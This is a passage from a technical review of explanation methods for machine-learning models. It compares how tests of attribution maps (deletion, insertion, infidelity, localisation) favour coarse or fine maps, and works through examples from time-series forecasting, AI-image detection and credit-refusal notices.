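The barycentre map covered a wider area at a lead time of five hours than at one hour. Essafouri and colleagues attribute this to greater uncertainty at longer lead times, though a forecast further ahead may also depend on a larger region. The noise level and λ were the same at both lead times, so the widening did not come from a change in these settings.

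### A kernel that widens with lead time

NVExplain, a method for general time series, does build such widening in. Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, begin with the model's embedding, the list of numbers by which it represents a stretch of input. They slide the input window forward one step at a time and measure how far the embedding moves at each step. If m(a) is the movement that occurred a steps ago, the score of lag j for a forecast h steps ahead is

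S(j, h) = Σ m(a) exp(−a/s_h), summed over a from 0 to j − 1

A softmax then turns the scores for each lead time into positive shares that add up to 1. The lead time h affects the shares only through the kernel width s_h, which Li and colleagues set to increase with h.

The formula as printed also has an odd consequence. No movement is negative, so the running sum can only grow with the lag, and the oldest lag always gets the largest share. Yet the paper describes its map for weather data as concentrated on recent lags. The actual calculation may score each lag by its own term alone. The table compares the two versions for four lags with equal movements of 1 and a softmax temperature of 1:

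| Lag | Running sum, width 2 | Running sum, width 20 | Own term, width 2 | Own term, width 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (latest) | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 4 (oldest) | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

In both versions, the wider kernel moves weight towards older lags. The embedding's movements are the same for every lead time, and the formula does not use the model's forecasts, so every difference between the one-step and 72-step maps comes from the chosen widths. A model that repeats the latest value at every lead time depends on only one lag, but NVExplain would still give older lags more weight for its longer forecasts.

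Li and colleagues tested the method on MOMENT, a large pretrained forecasting model, with 128 lags and 72 lead times. For each lead time, they replaced the top-ranked lags with the dataset's average. The explanation passed if the forecast changed by enough, and by a set factor more than when they replaced random or low-ranked lags. These are the shares of lead times that passed:

| Method | Transformer temperature | Exchange rates | Influenza | Weather |
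|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVExplain, embedding movements | 99.1% | 88.9% | 67.1% | 96.3% |
| NVExplain, with local linear fits | 96.8% | 59.9% | 50.6% | 72.1% |
| TimeSHAP | 99.1% | 67.6% | 44.4% | 64.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 83.8% | 83.8% | 76.1% | 48.5% |

The method finds lags that matter, but the test does not show whether the differences it finds between lead times are right. If recent values matter at every lead time, one fixed ranking of the lags could pass the test at all 72. The paper's baselines include random scores, but it would help to add two simple controls that are missing, one that ranks the lags by recency alone and one that uses the same map for every lead time.

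The local linear fits in the second row use the model's actual forecasts at each lead time, so they could reveal a real difference between leads. They scored lower on all four datasets. Li and colleagues attribute this to errors in approximating a strongly nonlinear model with a linear one.

### Separating the kernel from the model

An analyst can first give every lead time the same kernel width. In NVExplain, this removes all the differences between lead times, so the kernel must be their source. In the rollouts for Zurich and Paris, the maps still change even when the explanation settings stay fixed.

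Another check changes the older history directly, without using a kernel. Tunyi (2026), in *Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations*, replaces all but the latest K time steps and measures the average change in the forecast. The smallest K that keeps this change below a tolerance shows how much history the model needs. For a network that forecast Beijing air pollution from 24 time steps, K was 4, with an average change of 0.046 and a tolerance of 0.049.

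Tunyi describes the influence of the older steps as "certified-zero". The test supports a weaker claim, because it averages over many forecasts and uses the replacement that changes those forecasts least. Some individual forecasts may still depend on older steps. The experiment covered only forecasts one step ahead, but an analyst could repeat it at each lead time and plot K against lead time.

The tolerance for such a plot needs care. Suppose a model sees only the sum of the slow and fast parts from the earlier example, and must estimate the slow part from past values. If the shocks to the two parts are equally large, the weights of the best forecast follow from standard filtering formulas. The last two columns give the number of recent values to keep so that raising all older values by 1 moves the forecast by less than the tolerance:

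| Steps ahead | Weight on latest value | K, tolerance 0.05 | K, tolerance 5% of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 68% | 5 | 6 |
| 50 | 68% | 1 | 6 |

A forecast 50 steps ahead hardly responds to any input, which is the only reason the model seems to need almost no history at that lead time under the fixed tolerance. With the proportional tolerance, K rises from 4 to 6 and then stays there. The model uses older history for longer forecasts, but its relative weights barely change between 10 and 50 steps because only the slow part still matters. A kernel that kept widening with lead time would wrongly show the history spreading further over that range.

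## How tests of explanations favour coarse or fine maps

In the last forecasting example, the tolerance of the test determined how much history the model seemed to need. Similarly, the step size of a deletion test, which is the number of pixels it removes at each step, can determine whether a coarse or a fine attribution map scores better.

### One pixel or two at a time

The four-pixel model from the section on hidden regions is small enough to test by hand. The first pixel contributes 0.4 to the output, the second contributes nothing, and the third and fourth are redundant copies of evidence that contributes 0.6. A fine map that scores each pixel by its Shapley value ranks the pixels 1, 3, 4, 2. A coarse map that scores them in pairs ranks them 3, 4, 1, 2, if we order the pixels within each pair from left to right.

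Removing one pixel at a time in the fine map's order lowers the output from 1 to 0.6, 0.6, 0 and 0. In the coarse map's order, the outputs are 1, 0.4, 0 and 0. The table gives the areas under these curves, along with those for steps of two pixels and for insertion from an image of zeros:

| Test | Fine map | Coarse map | Better map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, one pixel per step | 0.425 | 0.475 | Fine |
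| Deletion, two pixels per step | 0.55 | 0.45 | Coarse |
| Insertion, one pixel per step | 0.725 | 0.675 | Fine |
| Insertion, two pixels per step | 0.75 | 0.55 | Fine |

When the test removes one pixel at a time, the coarse map falls behind after its first removal, because the fourth pixel still supplies the evidence that the third one carried. Removing two pixels at a time skips this stage, so the coarse map scores better.

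Insertion at the same two-pixel step gives the opposite result. Pixels 1 and 3 restore the full output because one copy of the redundant evidence is enough, while the coarse map ranks both copies first. Both results are correct, since hiding pixels 3 and 4 lowers the output most and keeping pixels 1 and 3 preserves the most output. No ranking of these four pixels is best on both tests. The order 3, 1, 4, 2 has the best possible insertion score at single-pixel steps, 0.775, but its deletion score of 0.525 is worse than that of either map.

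Coarse maps also contain many ties because every pixel in a block has the same score. If the software happened to delete the second pixel before the first, the coarse map's deletion score at single-pixel steps would worsen from 0.475 to 0.575.

### Grid size on a real network

In 2022, *Making Sense of Dependence* measured a similar effect on photographs. Its method lays a grid over the image, hides random cells, and scores each cell by how strongly the output depends on whether that cell is visible. The paper varied the grid for MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It averaged each result over 27 runs with different numbers of masks and different ways of sampling them. The last column subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score:

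| Grid | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 | 0.414 | 0.101 | 0.313 |
| 6 by 6 | 0.402 | 0.097 | 0.305 |
| 7 by 7 | 0.390 | 0.094 | 0.296 |
| 8 by 8 | 0.372 | 0.093 | 0.279 |
| 9 by 9 | 0.354 | 0.092 | 0.262 |
| 10 by 10 | 0.340 | 0.090 | 0.250 |

The deletion result improves by 11% and the insertion result worsens by 18% from the coarsest grid to the finest. Scores on a finer grid may be noisier because there are more cells to score, but noise alone would probably have worsened both results.

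According to the paper, a map that pinpoints the decisive region does better on deletion because the output falls quickly. A more spread-out map does better on insertion, which starts from a black image, because it also adds useful secondary evidence. In the four-pixel model, the finer map did better on insertion, so the paper's trend isn't a general rule. The results probably differ because a photograph classifier needs connected areas to recognise anything, while the four-pixel model can use a single pixel.

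Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score doesn't cancel the two tendencies. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) proposed the DiffID measure, based on the difference between insertion and deletion, to reduce the problem of unfamiliar images. In the table, the simple difference is best for the coarsest grid, because insertion changes nearly seven times as much as deletion. The comparisons of blur, spectral and wavelet methods in earlier sections used insertion minus deletion, so they may also have favoured coarse maps.

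The same tension appears between methods. These are results from the paper's main comparison, in which both its own method and RISE used a 7 by 7 grid:

| Method | MobileNetV2, deletion | MobileNetV2, insertion | ResNet50, deletion | ResNet50, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.088 | 0.246 | 0.127 | 0.379 |
| Dependence method | 0.093 | 0.392 | 0.105 | 0.481 |
| RISE | 0.115 | 0.443 | 0.114 | 0.554 |

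On MobileNetV2, the deletion and insertion tests rank the three methods in opposite orders. SmoothGrad's maps, which are the finest, do best on deletion and worst on insertion. But on ResNet50 SmoothGrad does worst on both, so a fine map doesn't guarantee a good deletion score. The paper also reports μ-Fidelity, but this test could not separate the three methods on MobileNetV2, where they scored between 0.120 and 0.126 with margins of error of about 0.03.

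### Images unlike the training data

A deletion test is meant to remove evidence, but it also adds edges to the image. Deleting 10% of the pixels in a 224 × 224 image removes about 5,000. If they form a single square, its border is about 280 pixels long, but if they are scattered at random, they share about 18,000 edges with intact pixels. Sharp dots all over an image may disrupt a classifier's prediction even where the missing pixels carried no evidence. A speckled map could therefore get a good deletion score partly because deleting scattered pixels damages the image.

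Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, point out that a network may never have seen images with blacked-out pixels in training and may mistake those pixels for an additional object. For one photograph they show, the deletion score ranked Guided Integrated Gradients first, a method that adapts its path to the model, while the insertion score ranked Blur Integrated Gradients first. The choice between tests matters because the maps differ widely. Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the average correlation between maps from different methods was 0.48 for ResNet-50 and 0.22 for ConvNeXt-tiny, a newer convolutional network.

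Their own test avoids large changes by using an adversarial attack to alter every pixel slightly. It then undoes these alterations in the order given by the map. With a good map, the original prediction should return quickly.

Nieradzik and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods on 15 combinations of dataset and network, and SmoothGrad came first. They report that their test ranked the methods more consistently across these combinations than insertion and deletion did. It was also the only test to pass all their sanity checks with simple baseline maps.

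The result is strong evidence that SmoothGrad finds pixels to which a network is sensitive, but it doesn't show that SmoothGrad is the best explanation at every scale. The attack moves each pixel by the same amount ε in the direction its gradient indicates. For a small ε, undoing the change to one pixel restores about ε times the absolute value of its gradient. Ranking pixels by absolute gradient is therefore close to ideal for this test, which favours gradient methods.

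The two-feature model x₁ + 0.2 sin(20x₂) shows how much depends on ε. The attack lowers both features by ε, starting where the ripple in x₂ rises most steeply:

| Attack size ε | Output restored by undoing x₁ | Output restored by undoing x₂ | Best first feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | x₂ |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | x₂ |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.15 | x₁ |

At ε = 0.2, the attack moves x₂ past the trough and up the other side of the ripple, so undoing the change lowers the output. The best ranking reverses at ε ≈ 0.12. A test based on small changes keeps the images close to the training data, but someone still has to choose the scale of those changes.

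### A baseline that suits the map

An insertion test compares each pixel with its value in a starting image, just as Integrated Gradients compares each pixel with its value in a baseline. If the starting image and the baseline are the same, the Integrated Gradients map has an advantage in the test.

For the linear model from the wavelet section, with the gradient (1, −1, 1, 1) and the input 9, 7, 3, 5, Integrated Gradients from black ranks the pixels 1, 4, 3, 2. Starting from a uniform 6, which is what an extremely strong blur would leave, it gives 3, −1, −3 and −1, so their order is 1, 2, 4, 3, with a tie between the middle two. These are the insertion scores for both maps, adding one pixel at a time:

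| Start of the test | Map made from black | Map made from grey |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 11.25 | 5.75 |
| Uniform 6 | 12.75 | 13.25 |

Each map scores best when the test starts from that map's own baseline. This may have helped Blur Integrated Gradients in Murphy and Shrestha's test. The example shows only that such an advantage is possible. Measuring its size for real photographs would require testing the same maps from several starting images.

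The starting image also limits what an insertion test can detect. A blurred photograph still contains the broad colours, so if a classifier recognises a beach from its blue and yellow areas, its output may be high before the test inserts anything. The insertion curve then can't rise much, and a map that correctly marks those areas scores almost no higher than one that doesn't.

### Maps that outline the object

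Localisation tests compare a map with an outline of the object. Nieradzik and colleagues argue against treating such outlines as the correct answer. If a network relies on the background, a good map should highlight the background, but it would then score poorly on a localisation test.

Even when the network does use the object, these tests can favour a map that is too broad. Suppose the object covers four pixels of a 16-pixel image, and the network uses only one of them. Average precision, a common measure, ranks pixels by their scores and is higher when the object's pixels come before the others. A map that marks only the decisive pixel, with zero everywhere else, has an average precision of 0.44. A map that gives equal scores to the object's four pixels and to four background pixels has 0.50, even though it marks twice the area of the object and doesn't single out the decisive pixel.

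Photographers also tend to put the subject in the middle, so a bright blob at the centre of every map can overlap well with the objects without using any information from the network.

### An audit of heatmaps for AI-image detectors

In a July 2026 audit, *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues compared such uninformative maps with real ones. They built a detector for AI-generated photographs in online shopping reviews and asked whether a heatmap could serve as evidence, since a marketplace that rejects a refund claim because of a fake photograph may have to justify the decision.

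They tested 18 maps, including three controls that ignore the detector: random noise, a blob in the centre, and the edges in the photograph. The main test blurred regions in the order of each map and recorded how far the detector's raw score fell on average. They repeated this on 200 photographs with local AI edits and 60 that were entirely AI-generated. The first two columns of results give each map's advantage over the random map. The last gives the average precision with which the map located the edit:

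| Map | Advantage, edited | Advantage, generated | Precision on the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.177 | 0.106 | Too few usable maps |
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.113 | 0.256 |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 | 0.078 | 0.360 |
| Region ensemble | 0.155 | 0.059 | 0.466 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.128 | 0.069 | 0.197 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.119 | 0.069 | 0.180 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 | −0.042 | 0.112 |
| Centre control | 0.037 | −0.058 | 0.462 |
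| Edge control | 0.015 | −0.037 | 0.380 |
| Random control | 0 | 0 | 0.170 |

Attention rollout combines a transformer's attention weights across its layers. The region ensemble is the researchers' own method, which combines three maps over superpixels.

Kuturin and colleagues compared 17 maps with the random map. Twelve did reliably better than it on edited photographs and eight did on generated ones, but the centre and edge controls did not on either. The centre control still located the edits about as precisely as the best real map, and far more precisely than occlusion or SmoothGrad, which had both passed the main test. In the pointing game, the edge control scored highest among the maps available for every photograph, at 65.0%, ahead of occlusion at 60.5% and the centre control at 56.0%.

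The size of the edit affects this comparison. On 58 photographs with small edits, the region ensemble had a precision of 0.336 and the centre control 0.290. On the eight with the largest edits, the centre control scored higher, at 0.925 against 0.743, because a very large edit almost always covers the centre. The outlines are also imperfect, because they mark where someone asked the editing tool to make a change. In 37 of the full set of 368 edits, most of the actual change lay outside the outline.

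The same RISE map can pass one test and fail another, depending on how each test uses the map's scores. RISE had the largest advantage on edited photographs, a measure that depends only on the order of the regions. But only five of its 200 maps contained any positive scores, so Kuturin and colleagues did not rank its localisation results.

Gradient maps passed the main test but scored lower than RISE and occlusion, which make their maps by hiding regions, as the test does. When Mehrpanah and colleagues compared SpectralLens with SmoothGrad, they removed single pixels, which suits fine maps better. The two studies also used different models and different replacements for the removed pixels, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of step size. Isolating it would require testing the same maps by removing both single pixels and patches.

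The test's result also seems to depend on the replacement it uses. On an earlier version of the detector, the superpixel maps' advantage changed sign when the test used the average colour instead of blur. Kuturin and colleagues did not repeat this check on the final detector. The earlier detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no map had a reliable advantage over the random one, so the differences that changed sign may have been small. The same maps succeeded on the final detector, so a map can fail the test because the model is unresponsive rather than because the explanation is bad.

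The random control's score may depend on its scale. Random noise selects scattered regions, while the centre control removes one connected area. Signs of AI generation can be spread over the whole image, so blurring scattered regions could weaken more of them. This might explain why the centre control did worse than the random one on generated photographs. A random map made of connected blobs would test this.

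### Criteria that reverse each other

The conflict between the two four-pixel maps is an example of the reversals that Shanklin and colleagues call rank non-equivalence. Their proof covers every pair of these three criteria:

- Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output after removing the selected features. A larger fall is better.
- Sufficiency is the fall in the output when only the selected features remain. A smaller fall is better.
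- Infidelity is the average squared error when the scores predict how the output responds to changes in the input. A smaller error is better.

The fine map scores the four pixels 0.4, 0, 0.3 and 0.3. The coarse map splits each pair's total evenly, which gives 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. The first two criteria use the top two pixels in each map, while infidelity is measured by removing each pixel in turn.

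| Criterion | Fine map | Coarse map | Better map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.4 | 0.6 | Coarse |
| Sufficiency | 0 | 0.4 | Fine |
| Infidelity | 0.045 | 0.065 | Fine |

If the infidelity test removes the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4) instead of single pixels, both maps predict the changes perfectly and have zero infidelity. The test therefore doesn't show that the coarse map assigns importance to the irrelevant second pixel.

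Shanklin and colleagues write eight published criteria in a common form. Each criterion specifies which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Scale depends on the first of these, because the altered inputs may differ from the original by one pixel, a large patch or a little noise.

Shanklin and colleagues also reason that the criteria are not imperfect measurements of a single quantity, because they conflict even though the results in the table are exact. They conclude that the general requirement to represent the model accurately is incomplete, since the same scores allow several readings, and argue that the explanation's purpose can justify choosing one.

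### Does the intended use settle the choice?

One could argue that this disagreement is harmless because the two criteria measure different things. Someone who wants to know what a prediction depends on would use comprehensiveness, and someone who wants a small set of features that supports the prediction would use sufficiency.

This reply works for the choice between those two criteria. It also rules out some poor choices, such as using an object's outline to judge whether a network relies on the background. But the purpose doesn't always determine the scale. Suppose we want to know what the four-pixel prediction depends on. If each map selects one pixel, comprehensiveness is 0.4 for the fine map and 0 for the coarse one. If each selects two, it is 0.4 for the fine map and 0.6 for the coarse one, even though the question and the criterion are the same. A deletion score averages over several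 pixel counts, but its step size determines which counts it includes.

Shanklin and colleagues examine credit refusals, where the rules for explanations are unusually detailed. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors or improve their applications.

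Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons. It groups related features, such as several measures of credit history, into factors and computes each factor's Shapley value for the change from an approved reference profile to the applicant. The factors with the largest values become the stated reasons. Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure amounts to ranking notices by one criterion, a form of correlation. They find that the setting justifies some of the procedure's choices but leaves others open.

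Grouping features in a table is much like choosing a patch size in an image. Suppose the lender's risk score followed the four-pixel model, with x₃ and x₄ as two measures of credit history. Taken separately, x₁ would have a Shapley value of 0.4 and each measure 0.3, so x₁ would be the main reason for refusal. If the two measures were grouped, credit history would have a value of 0.6 and become the main reason. A lender can reasonably group measures that mean the same thing to an applicant, but "credit history" could cover two measures or ten.

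The choice of baseline also remains open. The official interpretation of the rules gives two example methods for scoring systems. One finds the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average of people who just passed, and the other compares the applicant with the average of all applicants. In this invented case, they give different main reasons:

| | Income | Payment history |
|---|---|---|
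| Applicant's points | 20 | 30 |
| Average of those who just passed | 35 | 40 |
| Shortfall | 15 | 10 |
| Average of all applicants | 38 | 52 |
| Shortfall | 18 | 22 |

The main reason is income in the first comparison and payment history in the second. The stated purposes give some grounds for choosing between them. An applicant who wants to pass next time may learn more from a comparison with people who narrowly passed, but both methods are consistent with the interpretation.

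Disagreement is harmless only if the purpose also determines these remaining choices, or if the choices don't change the result. Otherwise, a lender could compute several defensible explanations and send the one hardest to challenge. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier legal research that warns of this risk.

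## Judging whether an explanation at a given scale is faithful

A lender is less able to choose a convenient explanation if each one comes with predictions that an outsider can test. A SmoothGrad map is the gradient of the smoothed model, so its predictions are about that model rather than the original. The smoothed model may reach a different decision from the original, and this is the easiest thing to check.

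### Does the smoothed model still make the prediction?

Suppose a lender computes f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.2 sin(20x₂) and approves any application with an output above 0.7. For an applicant with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.079, the sine term is near its peak, so the output is 0.8 and the lender approves. Smoothing lowers that peak, reducing the output to 0.72 at σ = 0.05 and 0.63 at σ = 0.1, and the output crosses 0.7 at σ ≈ 0.059. A map at σ = 0.1 would therefore explain the approval using a smoothed model whose output is below the approval threshold.

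This check takes almost no extra computation, because computing the gradients for the noisy copies already requires computing the network's outputs for them. For a classifier, the analyst should average each class's score over the copies, since the score for "gazelle" can stay high while another class overtakes it. The share of copies that keep the original class is also worth reporting, because an average probability of 0.55 could mean that every copy is near 0.55, or that half are at 0.9 and half at 0.2. For LIME, the equivalent check compares the fitted line's value at the input with the model's output there.

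SpectralLens averages over noise levels up to the one where the classifier's uncertainty peaks, and by that level the classifier's prediction may already have changed.

A map can pass the check without being faithful. At x₂ = 0, the smoothed output equals the original output at every σ, but the score of x₂ falls from 4 without noise to 0.001 at σ = 0.2.

### Testing with changes of matching size

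The next test compares the changes that a map predicts with the changes that occur. To get a prediction, the analyst multiplies each feature's score by the change in that feature. These are the results for the same model, starting from x₂ = 0:

| Change | Actual effect | Predicted, no smoothing | Predicted, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise x₁ by 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Raise x₂ by 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.000 |
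| Raise x₁ by 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Raise x₂ by 0.5 | −0.11 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The unsmoothed map is correct for the small changes. For the large changes, the smoothed map correctly ranks x₁ first, and its error for x₂ is 0.11, compared with 2.11 for the unsmoothed map.

A single step is weak evidence because the result depends on where the step lands on the ripple. For example, raising x₂ by 0.4 instead of 0.5 would increase the output by 0.20. A better test uses many random changes with a typical size of σ. These changes should match the smoothing noise because, by Agarwal and colleagues' theorem, a SmoothGrad map is also the best linear fit to the model's outputs under that noise.

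A map made by hiding 32-pixel patches should be tested by hiding 32-pixel patches, and a wavelet map by changing the wavelet coefficients at the scale being explained. The pattern of the change matters as well as its size. Noise added independently to each pixel barely changes a region's average brightness, so a SmoothGrad map that passes a test with such noise may still fail to predict the effect of covering a dog's ear.

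Small and large changes require different maps only if the model is nonlinear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider maps that satisfy three conditions: the scores add up to the change in the output from the baseline, a feature with no effect scores zero, and the map of a sum of two models is the sum of their maps. They prove that, for a smooth model, any such map equals the gradient times each feature's distance from the baseline, plus a remainder that is zero when the model is linear.

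In the two-feature model, with both features at 0.5 and a baseline of 0, the only scores that meet these conditions are 0.50 and −0.11, the actual effects in the table. The gradient at the baseline gives 0.50 and 2.00, so the remainder for x₂ is −2.11. Taimeskhanov and Garreau also bound the remainder, but their bound grows with both the number of features and the curvature. It will rarely be tight enough to use for a photograph with 150,528 values, so trying the changes is more informative.

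### Infidelity at a stated size

Infidelity turns this test into a single number. Sarpong and Commey define it as

E[(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

where I is a random change to the input and φ is the map. The first term is the predicted change in the output and the second is the actual change. The table gives the square root of infidelity, which is the typical error, for four maps of the two-feature model at x₂ = 0. The changes are Gaussian, and each column uses a different standard deviation:

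| Map | Changes of 0.01 | Changes of 0.05 | Changes of 0.1 | Changes of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0.001 | 0.094 | 0.370 | 0.812 |
| σ = 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.051 | 0.229 | 0.505 |
| σ = 0.1 | 0.034 | 0.107 | 0.131 | 0.178 |
| σ = 0.2 | 0.039 | 0.131 | 0.141 | 0.141 |

For changes of 0.05 and above, the best map is the one whose σ equals the size of the changes. This follows from the mathematics, so it can't show which σ to use. If an analyst picks the size of the changes to match a map's σ, that map is guaranteed to score best. The analyst has to base the size on the question being studied, for example on how much a sensor's readings usually drift.

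The size of the error is more informative than the ranking. Input changes of 0.2 typically move the output by 0.245, and the best map's prediction of that movement is off by 0.141. This leaves a third of the squared variation unexplained. Here this share equals one minus the R² of the local linear fit from the section on LIME. If the share is large, no set of feature scores describes the model well at that scale, and a plot of the output against each feature would be a better explanation.

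An infidelity value is hard to interpret without this comparison. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a credit model that predicts the probability of default, where the explanation has an infidelity of 0.012 under noise of 0.1. Its typical error is the square root of 0.012, or about 0.11. If the noise usually changes the predicted probability by only 0.05, a map of zeros would have lower infidelity.

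The illustration also uses Shapley values, which are amounts of output, while the formula takes slopes. For f(x) = 3x at x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the Shapley value is 6 and the slope is 3. Putting the Shapley value into the formula would double the predicted effect of every change. In this case, dividing the Shapley value by the distance from the baseline, 2, gives the correct slope.

Sarpong and Commey cite a result showing that averaging a map over nearby inputs makes it less sensitive to small changes in the input and, under certain conditions, does not increase its infidelity. They conclude that stability and faithfulness are not strictly opposed, and that the conflict is between describing the model at one point and describing it over a neighbourhood.

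### Two networks trained on separate photographs

A study from 2025 does report a trade-off between stability and "fidelity", but it uses the second word differently. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, wanted to know how much a map depends on which examples a network happened to see in training. They trained two ResNet50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs. They ran a similar experiment with ResNet34 on CIFAR10, a dataset of small images. Two measures describe the results:

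- The stability error is the average distance between the two networks' maps of the same test image.
- The fidelity error is the average distance between a network's smoothed map and its own unsmoothed map.

On both datasets, the stability error fell consistently and the fidelity error rose consistently as σ increased. Ye and Farnia found the same pattern with ten networks trained on ten separate parts of ImageNet, using noise of up to 30%.

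Their fidelity measure is how close a map is to the raw gradient map, not how faithful it is to the model, so the raw map scores perfectly for any model. In the two-feature example, the map at σ = 0.2 has a fidelity error of 4.0, but it predicts the effect of input changes of 0.2 nearly six times more accurately than the raw map does.

Smoothing can also lower the stability error without making the networks themselves more alike. Suppose a second network computes x₁ − 0.2 sin(20x₂), which turns the first network's ripple upside down. At x₂ = 0, the raw maps of the two networks are (1, 4) and (1, −4), a distance of 8 apart. At σ = 0.2 the distance is only 0.003, yet the networks still respond to x₂ in opposite ways. Distances also shrink whenever smoothing makes all the gradients smaller, even if the patterns in the maps agree no better.

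Ye and Farnia's other two measures are less vulnerable to this shrinkage. One is the visual similarity of the maps, and the other is the overlap between their 500 highest-scoring pixels, which is the number of shared pixels divided by the number in either set. They calculated both on 512 test images, with 15% noise and 100 noisy copies. Swin-T in the table is a transformer:

| Networks and method | Similarity, plain | Similarity, smoothed | Overlap, plain | Overlap, smoothed |
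|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different training images, gradient | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Different training images, Integrated Gradients | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| Different training images, Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |
| Different training recipes, gradient | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| ResNet50 and Swin-T, gradient | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-tiny, gradient | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |

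Smoothing increased the overlap in all 18 comparisons that Ye and Farnia tabulate and the visual similarity in 15 of them, but the overlap remained small. A value of 0.122 means that the maps from two networks of the same design share about 109 of their top 500 pixels, compared with about 57 without smoothing and about five expected by chance. Ye and Farnia also report that the benefit by these measures is greatest at a suitable σ, which suggests that more noise does not always bring the maps closer.

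The theory in the paper gives upper limits on both errors. The limit on the stability error is proportional to

σ^(−1/(βc + 1))

Here β measures how sharply the training loss curves as the network's weights change, and c sets the size of the training steps. Doubling σ lowers the limit by 29% if βc = 1, but by only 7% if βc = 9. The limit applies to the worst case when one training example is replaced, whereas the experiments replaced the entire training set because retraining for single examples would have taken too long.

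The fidelity error is at most Λσ√m, where m is the number of input values and Λ depends on the network's weights. This limit grows in proportion to σ. The factor σ√m is also the typical distance between a noisy copy and the input.

This second limit requires an activation function without a sharp corner. It fails, for example, for a network that consists of a single ReLU with an input just above zero. The gradient there is 1, but about half of the noisy copies fall below zero, where the gradient is 0. The smoothed gradient and the error are therefore both about 0.5, even when the noise is so small that the limit is close to zero. ResNets use ReLUs, so this limit does not apply to them and cannot support the rise in fidelity error measured in the experiments.

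Both formulas are upper limits, so the actual errors may change at different rates. The experiments support the direction of the trade-off.

Ye and Farnia recommend favouring fidelity for debugging a misclassification and stability for learning about the world, such as which signs of anaemia appear in eye scans. Favouring stability makes sense for learning about the world because a sign that only one network uses may be an accident of its training. For debugging, closeness to the raw gradient helps only if the suspected cause is a tiny change. Two networks' maps may also differ because the networks work differently. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites research in which models with indistinguishable accuracy gave contradictory attributions for the same input.

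### Randomised weights and planted evidence

The weight-randomisation check requires an explanation map to change substantially when random weights replace the model's trained ones, because a map that stays the same can't be explaining what the model learned. Kasmi and colleagues ran this check on their wavelet maps. A related check uses a network trained on shuffled labels. Sarpong and Commey list SmoothGrad among the methods that have passed both checks and Guided Backpropagation among those that have failed both. They add that passing is necessary but not sufficient, since an uninformative map can change too.

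The scale affects how to interpret the result. Sarpong and Commey's credit example counts a cosine similarity below 0.1 as a pass. A 7 by 7 map has only 49 values, and if these are independent and centred on zero, the similarity between two unrelated maps will exceed 0.1 about a quarter of the time. If the scores are absolute values of such numbers, the expected similarity is about 0.64. It would be fairer to compare the result with the similarity between maps from two differently randomised networks at the same scale. Ye and Farnia leave the effect of σ on these checks to future work.

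Researchers can test an explanation against a known answer by planting evidence in the data. Sarpong and Commey describe a version for text, in which researchers insert words that reveal the correct label, confirm that the trained model relies on them, and check whether the explanation ranks them near the top. For images, one could add squares of several known widths to the training photographs of one class. Danese and colleagues used a similar idea in their checkerboard scenes.

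Such a test should vary the contrast of the squares as well as their width. Suppose a square is 0.05 brighter than its surroundings and the network detects it from its average brightness. Noise of σ = 0.1 gives the average of a 4 by 4 square a standard deviation of 0.025, half the signal. For a 32 by 32 square, the standard deviation is 0.003. The same noise level could therefore prevent the smoothed model from detecting the small square while barely affecting its detection of the large one.

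The main limitation is that a planted mark is usually a single clean cue. Evidence in ordinary photographs is often faint or redundant, so a method that finds the planted mark may still miss such evidence. The test also requires training a network on altered data, so passing it supports the method and scale in general but does not confirm the map for any particular prediction by the original network.

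### Changes that the training covers

The matching test assumes that the model's response to an altered input is meaningful. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes this assumption explicit by splitting faithfulness into two conditions, agreement and validity. The paper is from Guide Labs, which developed the language model it presents.

Agreement requires that

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

for every change in a stated family. Δ is the actual change in the output, Δ̂ is the change that the scores predict, and ξ is the tolerance. Infidelity averages the errors, but this condition limits the worst one. In the two-feature model, the unsmoothed map meets a tolerance of 0.001 for changes in x₂ of up to 0.01. For changes of up to 0.5, no pair of scores can meet a tolerance of 0.1, because the ripple swings between 0.2 and −0.2 several times within that range. At that scale and tolerance, a faithful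 attribution map does not exist.

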